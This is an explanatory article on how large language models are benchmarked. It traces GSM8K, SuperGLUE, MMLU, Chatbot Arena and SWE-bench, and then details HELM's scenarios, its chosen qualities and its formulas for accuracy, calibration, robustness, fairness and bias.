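# Evaluating large language models: holistic benchmarks, survey taxonomies and what benchmarks measure

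## What a language-model benchmark is and how the field grew

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Developers train it on enormous amounts of writing until it can predict well how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress from year to year. Companies cite the scores, and governments have started to take an interest in them.

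Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, call a language model "a box that takes in text and generates text". The input is called the prompt and the output the completion. The model produces the completion a small piece at a time, choosing each piece by probability, so the same prompt can lead to different completions. The model has no separate part for law or translation, so users have to set it up for a particular job, usually by writing a prompt with an instruction and perhaps a few solved examples. Researchers call this adaptation.

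A benchmark also needs a way to mark the model's completions. For an open-ended question, the model writes a response, and a program finds the final answer in the text and compares it with the answer key. For a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can instead look at the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and count the most likely letter as its answer. The score is usually the percentage of questions (called "items") that the model got right.

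### GSM8K, piece by piece

GSM8K is a set of school maths problems from the AI company OpenAI. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released about 8,500 problems, 7,500 for training models and 1,000 for testing. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, 16 people share them equally, and the solver must work out how many each person gets (six). The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them.

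*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, uses GSM8K to show the parts that any benchmark has. The *construct*, which the review calls the "phenomenon", is what the benchmark's makers want to measure, here multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe reasoning directly, so the makers choose a *task* to stand in for it, here grade-school word problems. The *metric* turns answers into a number. GSM8K uses exact match, which checks whether the final figure agrees with the key. The *claim* is what someone concludes from that number.

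When OpenAI announced GSM8K, it compared its new system with a small sample of children aged 9 to 12. The children had scored 60% on a test from the dataset and the system had scored 55%, so OpenAI said the system "solves about 90% as many problems as real kids". That claim is limited to these problems and those children. The scores alone don't support the much broader claim that the system reasons almost as well as a ten-year-old.

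Things can go wrong at each joint. Exact match ignores the working, and as Cobbe and colleagues point out, some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning. Those get full marks. The reverse can happen as well. One of the sample problems in their paper has Tina buying 36 sodas for a party of six, at which three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. That makes 22 sodas drunk and 14 left over. The printed solution adds a stray 3 and arrives at 11, so under exact match a model that correctly answered 14 would lose the mark. (Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors serious enough to break them.)

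The task also requires skills other than the reasoning it is meant to measure. A model has to understand a short story and multiply correctly before its answer can show any reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator for the multiplication. Bean and colleagues would prefer to build this into the benchmark, since otherwise two teams can get different scores only because one of them supplied a calculator.

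A score also depends on how the model is used. OpenAI's 55% came from a system that generated 100 candidate solutions to each problem and used a second model, the "verifier", to pick the best. When the same team trained a smaller model to give the final number without any working, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school maths questions, but that people go wrong when they treat its results as a measure of "logical reasoning". That seems right, though they also note that models did markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the training data included the original ones. The leaderboard site CodeSOTA now lists models scoring 99% and above. Its top eleven scores are within 1.5 percentage points of each other, which is less than the 2% upper limit that Cobbe and colleagues gave for the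 share of faulty problems.

### Validity and reliability

Psychologists faced this difficulty long before computer scientists did. They couldn't check a questionnaire against a person's true personality, so they had to ask what would make its results believable. They use the term "construct validity" for how far a score supports claims about the construct, which is the trait or ability the test is meant to measure.

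It makes little sense to call a test valid without saying what claim it is meant to support. If a learner driver passes her theory exam, that is decent evidence that she knows the traffic rules, provided that the questions cover the rules broadly and she hasn't just memorised the question bank. It is much weaker evidence that she can drive safely at night in the rain.

A test is reliable if its scores change little when irrelevant things change, such as the day, the draw of questions or slight differences in wording. If a learner driver gets 46 out of 50 on Monday and 29 on Tuesday because of such changes, neither score is much use, however well the questions were chosen. A reliable test isn't necessarily valid, since fifty questions on the history of the motor car might give consistent scores without showing whether a learner knows who has right of way.

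Language models can be surprisingly unreliable. Liang and colleagues found that changing the details of the prompt could move one model's accuracy on the same use case from 30% to 80%.

### From reading passages to agents

In the mid-2010s, researchers lacked good data for teaching programs to read. The careful datasets were tiny (one well-known set had 2,640 questions), and the huge ones came from software that blanked out words in existing text. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a stretch of the passage itself, which makes marking easy. Their best program scored 51.0% and people scored 86.8% on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

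Most systems of the time did one job, such as answering SQuAD questions, and struggled with others. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) therefore combined nine existing English tasks, such as telling whether a film review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another. Several tasks had little training data, so a system had to apply what it had learned elsewhere. A website ranked the entrants by their average score across the nine tasks.

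GLUE remained hard for models for about a year. By July 2019 the best system averaged 88.4, above the 87.1 estimated for people without special training, although it beat them on only four of the nine tasks. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with *SuperGLUE*, a set of eight harder tasks. They asked other researchers for proposals, tested a current model on the promising ones, and dropped those it already did well on. This restored the gap between people and machines, but models had more or less closed it again within about another year. Selecting tasks that current models do badly on also doesn't guarantee that the tasks matter.

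By 2020, developers were training models on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, but the existing benchmarks tested very little of what was in them. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The model gets at most five solved examples in its prompt and no training on the task, so the score should reflect what it already knows. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 got 43.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Human scores varied widely, from 34.5% for online crowdworkers to an estimated 89.8% for experts, a figure based partly on real exam results and partly on educated guesses.

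BIG-bench was broader still. In *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks*, Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that 442 researchers contributed 204 tasks, deliberately choosing ones that models at the time couldn't do.

So there was no shortage of tests by 2022. The problem was that developers picked their own. Bommasani, Liang and Lee, in *Language Models are Changing AI*, pointed out that two major models, one from Google and one from Anthropic, did not share a single dataset in the papers that introduced them. Their answer, in November 2022, was Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a Stanford project that ran 30 models on the same broad set of uses under the same conditions and measured other qualities besides accuracy. Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of its core uses, and afterwards on 96.0%. (HELM is now history of a sort: under HELM's *Maintenance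 Mode Policy*, its leaderboards have taken no new evaluations since June 1, 2026.)

Meanwhile, people had begun to ask chatbots for things that have no answer key, such as a tactful letter or holiday advice. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website that evaluates models by visitors' votes instead. A visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes. The choices are A, B, a tie, or both bad, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). A statistical method turns the votes into a ranking. The site had gathered about 240,000 votes by January 2024 and more than 3 million by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

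Visitors bring their own questions, so models can't simply have memorised a fixed test. But the votes measure something different from a fixed test, namely what visitors to one website prefer, and a confident wrong answer can win if the visitor doesn't notice the mistake. Chiang and colleagues found, however, that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

Benchmarks also moved from answering questions to doing practical work. Earlier coding benchmarks had mostly consisted of small puzzles that could be solved in a few lines. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from twelve open-source software projects. The model has to change the project's code so that it passes the project's own tests, at least one of which failed before the human programmer's fix and passed after it. Any change that passes all the tests counts,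 even if it differs from the human's. The best model in the paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the cases, partly because a simple search program had chosen which files to show it. When given exactly the files that the human had edited, Claude 2 resolved 4.8%.

Later benchmarks test "agents", which are models that take actions in a series of steps, such as running code or clicking through a website, and see the result of each step before taking the next. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, attributes the shift to the fact that models in real use must cope with uncertainty and change their plans as they go, which fixed question sets don't test. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) gathers a non-exhaustive set of 44 papers on agent benchmarks from the three years to February 2026 and finds a severe shortage of benchmarks that grade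 the intermediate steps. As a result, an agent that fails at the last step of a long task often scores zero, the same as one that made no progress.

### Who runs the tests, and what for

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* distinguishes model developers, third-party evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers, and notes that their interests differ.

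Developers use scores to decide which changes to a model are worth keeping and whether it is safe to continue training or release it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a procedure in which a developer tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests those too, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators can check that the developer's tests measure the relevant capability and that the findings hold up. These checks are useful because independent testing doesn't always confirm developers' results, according to Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, co-chairs of the AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI (Help Net Security, *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*).

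Researchers at universities including Stanford, New York University, Berkeley and Princeton built many of the benchmarks in this history. They mostly want to compare models publicly and find out what the models can't yet do.

Governments were the last to join the field. Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes in 2023, and *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, counts eleven jurisdictions with such efforts. In June 2026 a US executive order set up a voluntary scheme for the government to test the most advanced models, with cybersecurity as one of its aims. The UK AI Security Institute argues that governments and businesses need good measurement to assess AI for their own purposes, and the international network it belongs to has written guidance for outside evaluators.

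One score can therefore help a developer choose between versions of a model, help a customer choose between products, and appear in a regulator's file. Anyone relying on it needs to know what the benchmark tested, how the score was produced, and what it shows about the model.

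## How HELM chose what to test

Earlier suites such as SuperGLUE and BIG-bench were collections of datasets, each with its own customary score, usually accuracy. Before choosing any datasets for HELM, Liang and colleagues tried to list what people might ask a language model to do and what qualities they might want in it. They then decided which parts of the list they could feasibly test. Readers can compare the finished benchmark with the list to see what is missing, which is hard to do with a collection of datasets that has no such list.

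HELM's design follows three principles. The benchmark should cover a broad range of uses and make clear what it leaves out. It should measure several qualities in each use, because an accurate model can still be slow, unfair to some speakers, or prone to errors when the input has a typo. It should also run the same tests on every model under the same conditions, so that differences in scores come from the models rather than from how they were tested.

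Before HELM, most benchmarks reported accuracy, and researchers who cared about toxic language tended to measure it separately, on a special dataset of prompts likely to provoke it. Bommasani and colleagues wanted to check for toxic language in ordinary uses of a model, such as answering questions or summarising the news. Otherwise, they feared, qualities like this would remain "second-class citizens to accuracy". HELM therefore gives each model a grid of scores, with uses down the side and qualities across the top, where SQuAD gives a single number and GLUE a row of them.

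### Task, domain and language

HELM calls each use of a language model a "scenario" and describes it by a task, a domain of text and a language. The domain covers what kind of text it is, who wrote it or whom it is about, and when it was written. Liang and colleagues give two examples: answering questions about doctors' present-day clinical notes in English, and spotting toxic tweets from Egypt in Arabic. HELM tested neither, since it had no clinical notes and no Arabic, but its scheme has a place for both, which makes the gaps easy to see.

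In practice, a scenario is a list of items, each with an input and one or more reference answers. One item in the film-review scenario is a complaint about *Caddyshack II*, with "negative" marked as the right answer.

The team listed the standard tasks in each of the 22 subject tracks of ACL 2022, a major conference on language processing. They removed tasks that an English, text-only model couldn't reasonably do, such as translation and image captioning. They then removed tasks that ordinary users never see, such as grammatical parsing and picking out the names in a text, which had mostly served as intermediate steps inside larger programs. That left question answering, information retrieval (finding the passages that answer a query), summarisation, sentiment analysis and toxicity detection. The team added "miscellaneous text classification" to represent the many unusual classification tasks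 that people might give a language model.

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" acknowledges that choosing what to test involved judgement, and it describes at least one omission as an oversight. It left out turning a table of data into prose, which is also a task for ordinary users.

A deeper problem with starting from a conference programme is that it only lists what researchers study. By 2022 companies were already selling language models to write advertising copy, a task that no ACL track covered. The team knew this, and remarked that nobody can imagine the full range of tasks until the technology exists. The omission of dialogue is more awkward, because it was on the ACL list and few tasks involve the user more. The team left it to a companion study of how people interact with models. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which works through dialogue, about two weeks after HELM came out.

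HELM's taxonomy is even vaguer about domains than about tasks. The team found domains harder to list, so they made no list and tried to vary the domains as they chose datasets. This weakens their claim that the taxonomy shows what the benchmark lacks, because readers can't check the tested domains against a list as they can with tasks.

The team aimed to cover tasks, domains and varieties of English separately because they lacked the datasets, labour and computing time to test every combination. They point out that this can hide important interactions. For example, a model might detect toxicity well in general but badly in comments by members of a marginalised group, where mistakes could matter most.

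### Sixteen core scenarios and 26 targeted ones

The team ended up with 16 "core" scenarios, on which they measured as many of the qualities as they could.

| Task | Core scenarios | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 9 | Google queries (with and without a Wikipedia passage to consult), yes/no questions, stories and film scripts, conversations, common sense, basic science, popular misconceptions, and MMLU's 57 subjects |
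| Information retrieval | 2 | Web passages to rank by how well they answer a query |
| Summarisation | 2 | News articles |
| Sentiment analysis | 1 | Film reviews |
| Toxicity detection | 1 | Readers' comments on news sites |
| Miscellaneous classification | 1 | Eleven practical jobs, such as sorting bank customers' queries and finding unfair terms of service |

More than half of these test question answering. The team wanted that task to cover many domains and skills, but they used only one dataset for sentiment analysis because they lacked the engineering time to set up more.

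Liang and colleagues often chose datasets that made a particular quality measurable. They picked the film reviews because researchers had already produced altered versions in which the right answer changes, which are useful for testing robustness. They picked the news comments because the dataset records which demographic groups each comment mentions, so they could compare a model's accuracy across groups. For summarisation, they took the two datasets most studied in research on whether summaries stick to the facts of the article. Both consist of news, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that both had already drawn criticism and that other fields have more need of summaries.

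The 26 "targeted" scenarios test particular skills and risks, using measures suited to each. They fall into seven groups: knowledge of English, factual knowledge, reasoning, memorised copyrighted material, disinformation, bias and toxicity. The reasoning tests include GSM8K, which HELM ran without the calculator that Cobbe and colleagues had supplied.

HELM has 42 scenarios, and 21 of them had not appeared in any of the 33 earlier evaluations the team reviewed. Some were entirely new, including LegalSupport, a test of legal reasoning based on a rule of American legal writing. Lawyers and judges who cite a case must signal how strongly it supports their point, and "see" marks stronger support than "see also". The team collected sentences that cite two cases with signals of different strengths. The model has to pick the case that supports the sentence better, and the original writer's signals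 determine the correct answer.

For copyright, the team gave models the beginnings of passages from books, including 20 bestsellers, and checked whether the models continued them word for word. For disinformation, they tested two of the six tactics in an earlier study, partly because these call for short texts, which let the team evaluate more of them. For bias, they passed over the two datasets that most researchers had used, because a published critique had found serious flaws in their validity. They chose a newer dataset called BBQ, but warned that it might share some of the flaws.

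### From 32 desiderata to seven

HELM calls a quality that people want in a model a "desideratum". To collect these, the team read the calls for papers of conferences listed on an AI deadlines website and noted which qualities each research community studies. The combined list has 32 entries, from accuracy to emotional intelligence. The team concede that they were in effect polling academics, and that a larger and more varied group might have improved the list.

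HELM then kept only the desired qualities that met three conditions. Measuring a quality could not require assumptions about how the developer built the model, or more than "black-box" access, which means sending text in and getting text and probabilities back. It also could not depend on the wider system or society in which people use the model.

Seven desiderata passed:

- accuracy
- calibration, or whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right
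- robustness to disturbances such as typos
- fairness, or whether accuracy holds up across social groups
- bias in how the model's text represents those groups
- toxicity
- efficiency, mainly the time the model takes to respond

The other 25 failed for various reasons, which the team set out roughly as follows.

| What measuring it would require | Desiderata that HELM left out |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of how the developer made the model | causality, environmental impact, linguistic plausibility, memory efficiency, participatory design, privacy, sample efficiency, theoretical guarantees, training efficiency |
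| A model with a particular structure | credibility and provenance, explainability |
| More than black-box access | interpretability |
| Knowledge of the wider system | maintainability, reliability, security, transparency |
| Knowledge of the social context | accessibility, accountability, creativity, emotional intelligence, legality, morality, oversight, trustworthiness, user experience |

HELM still covers a few of these in part. The team estimated the energy and emissions of training where developers had disclosed enough information, and counted them under efficiency. The copyright tests touch on legality, and the disinformation tests touch on credibility.

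The filter took no account of how much anybody cared about a quality. The team sorted the conferences into nine groups, and privacy is on the list for eight of them. HELM dropped it. Toxicity is on the list for only two, and HELM kept it, because a program can scan a model's output for toxic language without knowing anything else about the model. (Fairness, rather pleasingly, is on all nine lists, while accuracy is on eight.)

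The grid shows what an outsider can measure from a model's answers. Suppose a benefits office is choosing between two models to help assess claims. It might reasonably ask whether staff can overrule the model, who is responsible for a wrongly refused claim, and whether claimants can understand what the model tells them. Two models with identical grids could differ completely on these questions of oversight, accountability and user experience, which someone who took the word "holistic" at face value might not think to ask.

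HELM had good reason to filter out measurements that require access to a model's inner workings. Only ten of its 30 models were open for anyone to download. Developers offered another 17 through paid online services, and the remaining three were closed to the public, although their owners gave the team access. The team could have examined the inner workings of the ten open models, but that column of the grid would have been blank for the other 20. Testing every model in the same way therefore limited HELM to the qualities it could measure on the least accessible ones.

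Better access to the models would help with some of what is missing, such as interpretability and perhaps privacy. It wouldn't do much for accountability or oversight, which depend at least as much on the organisation using the model as on the model itself. No benchmark of this type could score them, however much access developers gave. It seems fair to leave them out of the grid, as long as nobody assumes that the seven qualities HELM kept are the most important. The HELM team listed user experience among the gaps they most wanted people to fill.

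### Filling the grid

HELM's 16 core scenarios and seven desiderata make 112 pairs, and the team measured 98 of them (87.5%). Eight of the 14 unmeasured pairs are bias and toxicity on four question-answering tests, where the model only chooses among given answers and so writes no text that could be biased or toxic. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness on the two summarisation datasets. HELM mostly tests robustness and fairness by altering the input, for instance by adding typos or changing the dialect, and the team doubted that this would give a valid result for a long piece of writing.

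The models came from 12 organisations. Testing them took 4,939 runs, where a run is one model on one scenario, and about 17.4 million queries. The bill was $38,001 in fees for commercial models, which the companies covered with free credits, and about 19,500 hours of work by graphics processors for the open ones. (The fees that Liang and colleagues list model by model actually add up to $43,230. The difference is exactly three times $1,743, the figure they give for each of four models from the company Cohere, so they may have listed one bill four times.)

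Even with free credits, cost kept the team from testing all of OpenAI's models as fully as they had planned. They ranked every test from priority 1 to 4 and ran all models on the top two levels. They call these rankings subjective. For example, they might give the full set of news comments a low priority but rank the comments about nonbinary people higher, to make sure they catch unfairness towards this group.

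HELM's best-known figure is the rise in coverage of its core scenarios, from 17.9% to 96.0%. If anything, this understates the improvement, because the 17.9% includes every published result, whatever the test conditions. On HellaSwag, a popular test of common sense, some published scores came from models with extra training for the task and others from models that were only given a prompt. Several companies' models had no public results. The remaining 4% was missing because of technical problems, such as five models not supplying the probabilities that some scenarios need.

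But the percentages refer to HELM's own 16 scenarios. They show that the team ran nearly all the tests it had chosen on nearly all the models it could get. The 96% figure doesn't measure how much of the real use of language models those scenarios represent.

Identical conditions also suit some models better than others. HELM gave each model up to five solved examples in its prompt, but Google's T5 wasn't built to learn from examples in a prompt, and T0++ was designed to work without any. Their scores measure how well they perform when prompted this way. Liang and colleagues suggest that developers state how their models should be evaluated. This would help, but it would also let each developer choose its own conditions again.

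### The gaps the authors listed

As promised, the team described at length what was missing. HELM tested only English, leaving out languages such as Fula, a West African language with more than 65 million speakers and few if any datasets. It did include English from ten countries, such as Jamaica, Kenya and Singapore, as well as African American English on Twitter, but mainly in tests of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The team could run these tests because they need no labelled answers, but they are not much like anything a Kenyan user would ask a model to do. HELM later covered more languages, for example with *HELM Arabic* (2025), from the same research centre, Stanford CRFM.

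HELM also lists clinical, financial and educational text and customer service as missing, even though companies were adopting language models in these areas. This slightly overstates the gap, because the miscellaneous scenario includes the bank customers' queries and a task of detecting reports of harmful drug effects. HELM couldn't compare how well models handle text by people of different ages or social classes, because datasets seldom record who wrote what, and recording it may conflict with the writers' privacy. HELM adds that American social categories don't apply well in other countries, and gives the example of caste in India, which American datasets would miss.

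HELM also didn't test people working with a model over several turns, and it left out planning and the risks of spam and fraud. Some important models were missing too, including Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher, which the team couldn't access. The team points out that companies may also be running models inside their products that outsiders don't know about and so can't benchmark.

A bigger budget or more cooperative companies could close many of these gaps in coverage. The team also acknowledged uncertainty about validity and reliability, which is more serious because it affects the parts of the grid they did fill. The makers of each dataset had checked its quality in some way, but not to a common standard. Liang and colleagues therefore assumed that the datasets measure what they are meant to, and wrote that HELM's usefulness depends on this assumption. They said that the validity of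 the social bias measures had largely not been verified.

HELM also lacked uniform evidence of reliability. To save money, it used at most 1,000 items per scenario and ran each test only three times, with different solved examples in the prompt each time. The paper warns that some reported differences between models may not be statistically significant.

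## How HELM's seven measures are computed and what they found

HELM fills each cell of its grid by sending a model a batch of items, recording the completions (and their probabilities, where available), and running a program that turns them into a number. Liang and colleagues wanted the same programs to work on as many scenarios as possible without people having to read the output, and they accepted that this could make a measure less precise than one designed for one use case. Most problems with the seven measures come from that choice.

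### Accuracy

"Accuracy" in HELM is an umbrella term for whichever marking rule suits the task.

| Task | Rule | How a completion earns marks |
|---|---|---|
| Most multiple-choice questions | Exact match | It is identical to the answer in the key |
| Yes/no questions and classification | Quasi-exact match | It is identical once the program ignores capitals, punctuation and articles |
| Questions with short written answers | F1 | It shares words with the answer in the key |
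| Ranking web passages (one of two scenarios) | Reciprocal rank | It gets 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten |
| Summarisation | ROUGE-2 | It shares pairs of adjacent words with a reference summary |

F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the model's words that appear in the key, and recall (R) is the share of the key's words that appear in the model's answer. If the key is "Paris", the correct answer "Paris, France" and the wrong answer "not Paris" get the same score. Both have a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so their F1 is 0.67.

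Counting shared words works even less well for summaries, because two good summaries may share few phrases. Liang and colleagues found that ROUGE scores were much lower than their own impression of the summaries would suggest, and that the automated scores largely did not reflect the differences in quality they could see between models.

All these scores are averages over items, so a model can have high overall accuracy and still do badly on the items that concern a small group of people. In 2022 the most accurate model was OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which won more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons with the others. Matching a model's answers against an answer key still works for current models when a question has one short right answer.

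### Calibration

If a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 sentences a 0.7 probability of being toxic, about 700 of them should be toxic. Calibration is useful when a model handles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a person.

HELM takes the probability that a model gives to its chosen answer as its confidence. The program sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into bins of equal size, ten by default. It then works out how far the average confidence in each bin is from the share of right answers, and averages these gaps. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

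ECE = Σ (nᵢ / n) × |pᵢ − aᵢ|

Here n is the number of answers, nᵢ the number in bin i, pᵢ their average confidence and aᵢ their accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. Liang and colleagues illustrate the sum with eight predictions in two bins.

| | Confidence | Result | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin 1 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | right, wrong, wrong, right | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
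| Bin 2 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | right, wrong, right, right | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.225. The confidences are unrealistic, since no model would choose an answer to which it gave a probability of zero, but they keep the arithmetic simple. The model is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the second, and the absolute value bars in the formula stop these errors from cancelling out. One version of the formula in the paper's appendix omits the bars and, if taken literally, would give −0.125.

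A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidences are useful. Five of the eight predictions are right, so a model that gave each one a confidence of 0.625 would have an ECE of zero, but its confidences wouldn't help the user decide which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point in general terms. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026) reports the Brier score and AUROC alongside ECE. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. AUROC measures whether right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

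HELM's own remedy is selective classification, letting the model answer only when it is most confident. In the illustration, two of the three most confident predictions are right, so the selective accuracy is 0.67. HELM reports selective accuracy for the most confident 10% of answers and the average over every possible cut-off. In the illustration, that average is 0.76, compared with a plain accuracy of 0.625, so the model's confidence carries some information. A model whose confidence is always 0.2 too high would have a poor ECE but would still rank its answers correctly.

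Measuring calibration requires correct probabilities from the company that runs the model. Liang and colleagues describe three models from AI21 Labs as very poorly calibrated, with errors of roughly 0.5 or more on several question-answering tests. But elsewhere in the paper they say that AI21's service returned incorrect probabilities, and that they therefore don't report calibration for its models. Those incorrect probabilities probably caused the bad scores.

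### Confidence in models that reason first

In 2022 a model usually answered straight away, so the probability of its answer was a reasonable guide to its confidence. Many current models write out long reasoning first. Once such a model has written "so it must be B", it gives B a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning was bad.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) notes that these final probabilities can be "heavily saturated". The researchers added a request for an immediate answer of one token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes), recorded the probabilities of the options, and rescaled them with a correction fitted in an earlier phase. This method also requires token probabilities, so it doesn't work with a service that doesn't return them.

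Evaluators can instead ask the model how confident it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right for five reasoning models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The correlation was 0.48 for the other models. The non-reasoning chat models stated their confidence as a multiple of 5% in over 90% of cases, which suggests a fairly rough estimate. Overconfidence grew as the questions got harder.

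The results are less encouraging for questions about the future. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested several models on 300 questions from a prediction market and found ECEs from 0.120 to 0.395. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had the highest ECE, although its accuracy was comparable to the other models'. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than a constant forecast of 40% for every event. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models for ranges that should contain the true figure 95% of the time, but the ranges contained it far less often. More reasoning effort led to wider ranges but didn't improve calibration.

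These findings are compatible with the correlation of 0.94, because a model can be more confident on the questions it tends to get right and still be too confident on nearly all questions. Forecasting also differs from answering questions whose answers are already known.

Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared this method with token probabilities in models that take both images and text. Reasoning usually made the token probabilities worse calibrated, in one case raising the ECE from 0.047 to 0.200. But it improved the calibration of agreement in all sixteen combinations of model and dataset where the comparison was possible. Agreement looks like the best replacement for HELM's method because it doesn't require access to probabilities, though each question must be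 run several times.

The formula for ECE still works, but evaluators now have to choose which measure of confidence to use in it. A 2022 score based on token probabilities isn't comparable to a 2026 score based on a model's own estimate of its confidence, even though both are called ECE.

### Robustness and fairness

To measure robustness, HELM makes small changes to an item that shouldn't affect the answer. One of its examples is a multiple-choice question on econometrics, which asks for the best forecast of the next value in a series that follows a random walk. In the altered version, "what is the optimal" becomes "what's the best" and "forecast" becomes "forcast". The right answer is still the current value of the series. A model gets credit for an item only if it does well on every version, so its score on each item is its worst:

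Robustness = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ m(model(Tⱼ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an item, yᵢ its correct answer, Tⱼ one of the alterations, and m the usual accuracy metric. The original wording counts as one of the versions, so a model's robustness cannot exceed its accuracy.

The worst-case rule sharply lowers the scores of models that are guessing. Tossing a coin will answer half of a set of yes/no questions correctly, but if each question comes in three versions, with a separate toss for each, all three answers will be right for only one question in eight. This probably explains some of the largest drops in HELM. Meta's OPT fell from 51.3% accuracy to 8.8% at detecting toxicity in news comments that mention Black people, and from 50.8% to 24.3% in comments that mention white people. The gap between 8.8% and 24.3% may well matter, but OPT was already close to guessing on the original comments in both sets.

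A model should also change its answer when a change to the text calls for it. HELM could test this on only two scenarios, film reviews and yes/no questions, because people had to write the altered versions by hand. This test was harder than the one with typos and similar changes. GLM, the most accurate model on film reviews, lost only 1.7 points to those changes, but its score fell from 95.6% to 86.9% when small edits reversed the meaning of the reviews. On the yes/no questions, GPT-J got 55% of the originals right and had a robustness of 3.6%. A model that always says "yes" would score about the same, with about half the answers right and almost none right in both versions.

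HELM mostly measures fairness the same way, with different alterations. It rewrites an item from Standard American English into African American English, or swaps words linked to gender or race, and again takes the worst result. Liang and colleagues note that the altered text is still one group's writing with some words changed, so it misses other ways that groups' language differs.

When a dataset records who wrote a text or whom it is about, HELM also compares accuracy between groups directly. Every model was worse at predicting tweets in African American English than tweets in White English. OPT had the best score on the White English tweets, 1.506 bits per byte (lower is better), but scored 2.114 on those in African American English. At detecting toxic comments, Anthropic's model was right about 62.8% of those that mentioned Christians and 54.7% of those that mentioned Muslims. HELM didn't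 combine such gaps into one fairness score, because the right way to do so depends on the use.

Both measures need only a model's text input and output, so they still work on the newest models. However, they now take more compute because a reasoning model generates its reasoning from scratch for each altered version.

### Bias

Bias, unlike fairness, concerns how a model writes about social groups, whether or not its answers are right.

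The program counts words from fixed lists in everything the model wrote for a scenario. In HELM's illustration, four generated sentences contain five male words (such as "his" and "father") and two female ones (such as "her"). The male share is 5/7 and the female share 2/7, where equal treatment would be 1/2 each. The bias in representation is half the sum of the differences:

½ × (|5/7 − 1/2| + |2/7 − 1/2|) = 0.214

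To measure stereotypes, the program does the same calculation using only the texts that contain a particular word, such as "mathematician". If those texts contain three male words and one female word, the result is 0.25. HELM averages the results over a long list of professions.

This is easy to compute for any text, and it has serious flaws. The score doesn't show which group the model favours. It also treats equal mention as the ideal, even for a summary of an article about a men's football match. For race, HELM counts surnames on three lists, which it labels White, Hispanic and Asian. There is no list for Black people, and the "White" one includes Jackson and Williams, which are common names among Black Americans. (The printed list of female words has "femen" where "females" should be.)

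The score is also unstable when the counted words are rare. With three groups, the highest possible bias is 2/3, and a model gets that score for racial bias if it uses the surname Clark once and no other surname on the lists. On one test of questions about stories, all but three models scored exactly 0.667, and Liang and colleagues note that the models seldom used the listed surnames.

BBQ, the separate bias test in HELM, is better designed. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) describes it as a set of 58,492 questions, each with three possible answers: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and "unknown". A question might describe an old man and a young man at a cash machine and ask which was confused. The ambiguous version doesn't include enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". The other version adds the missing information.

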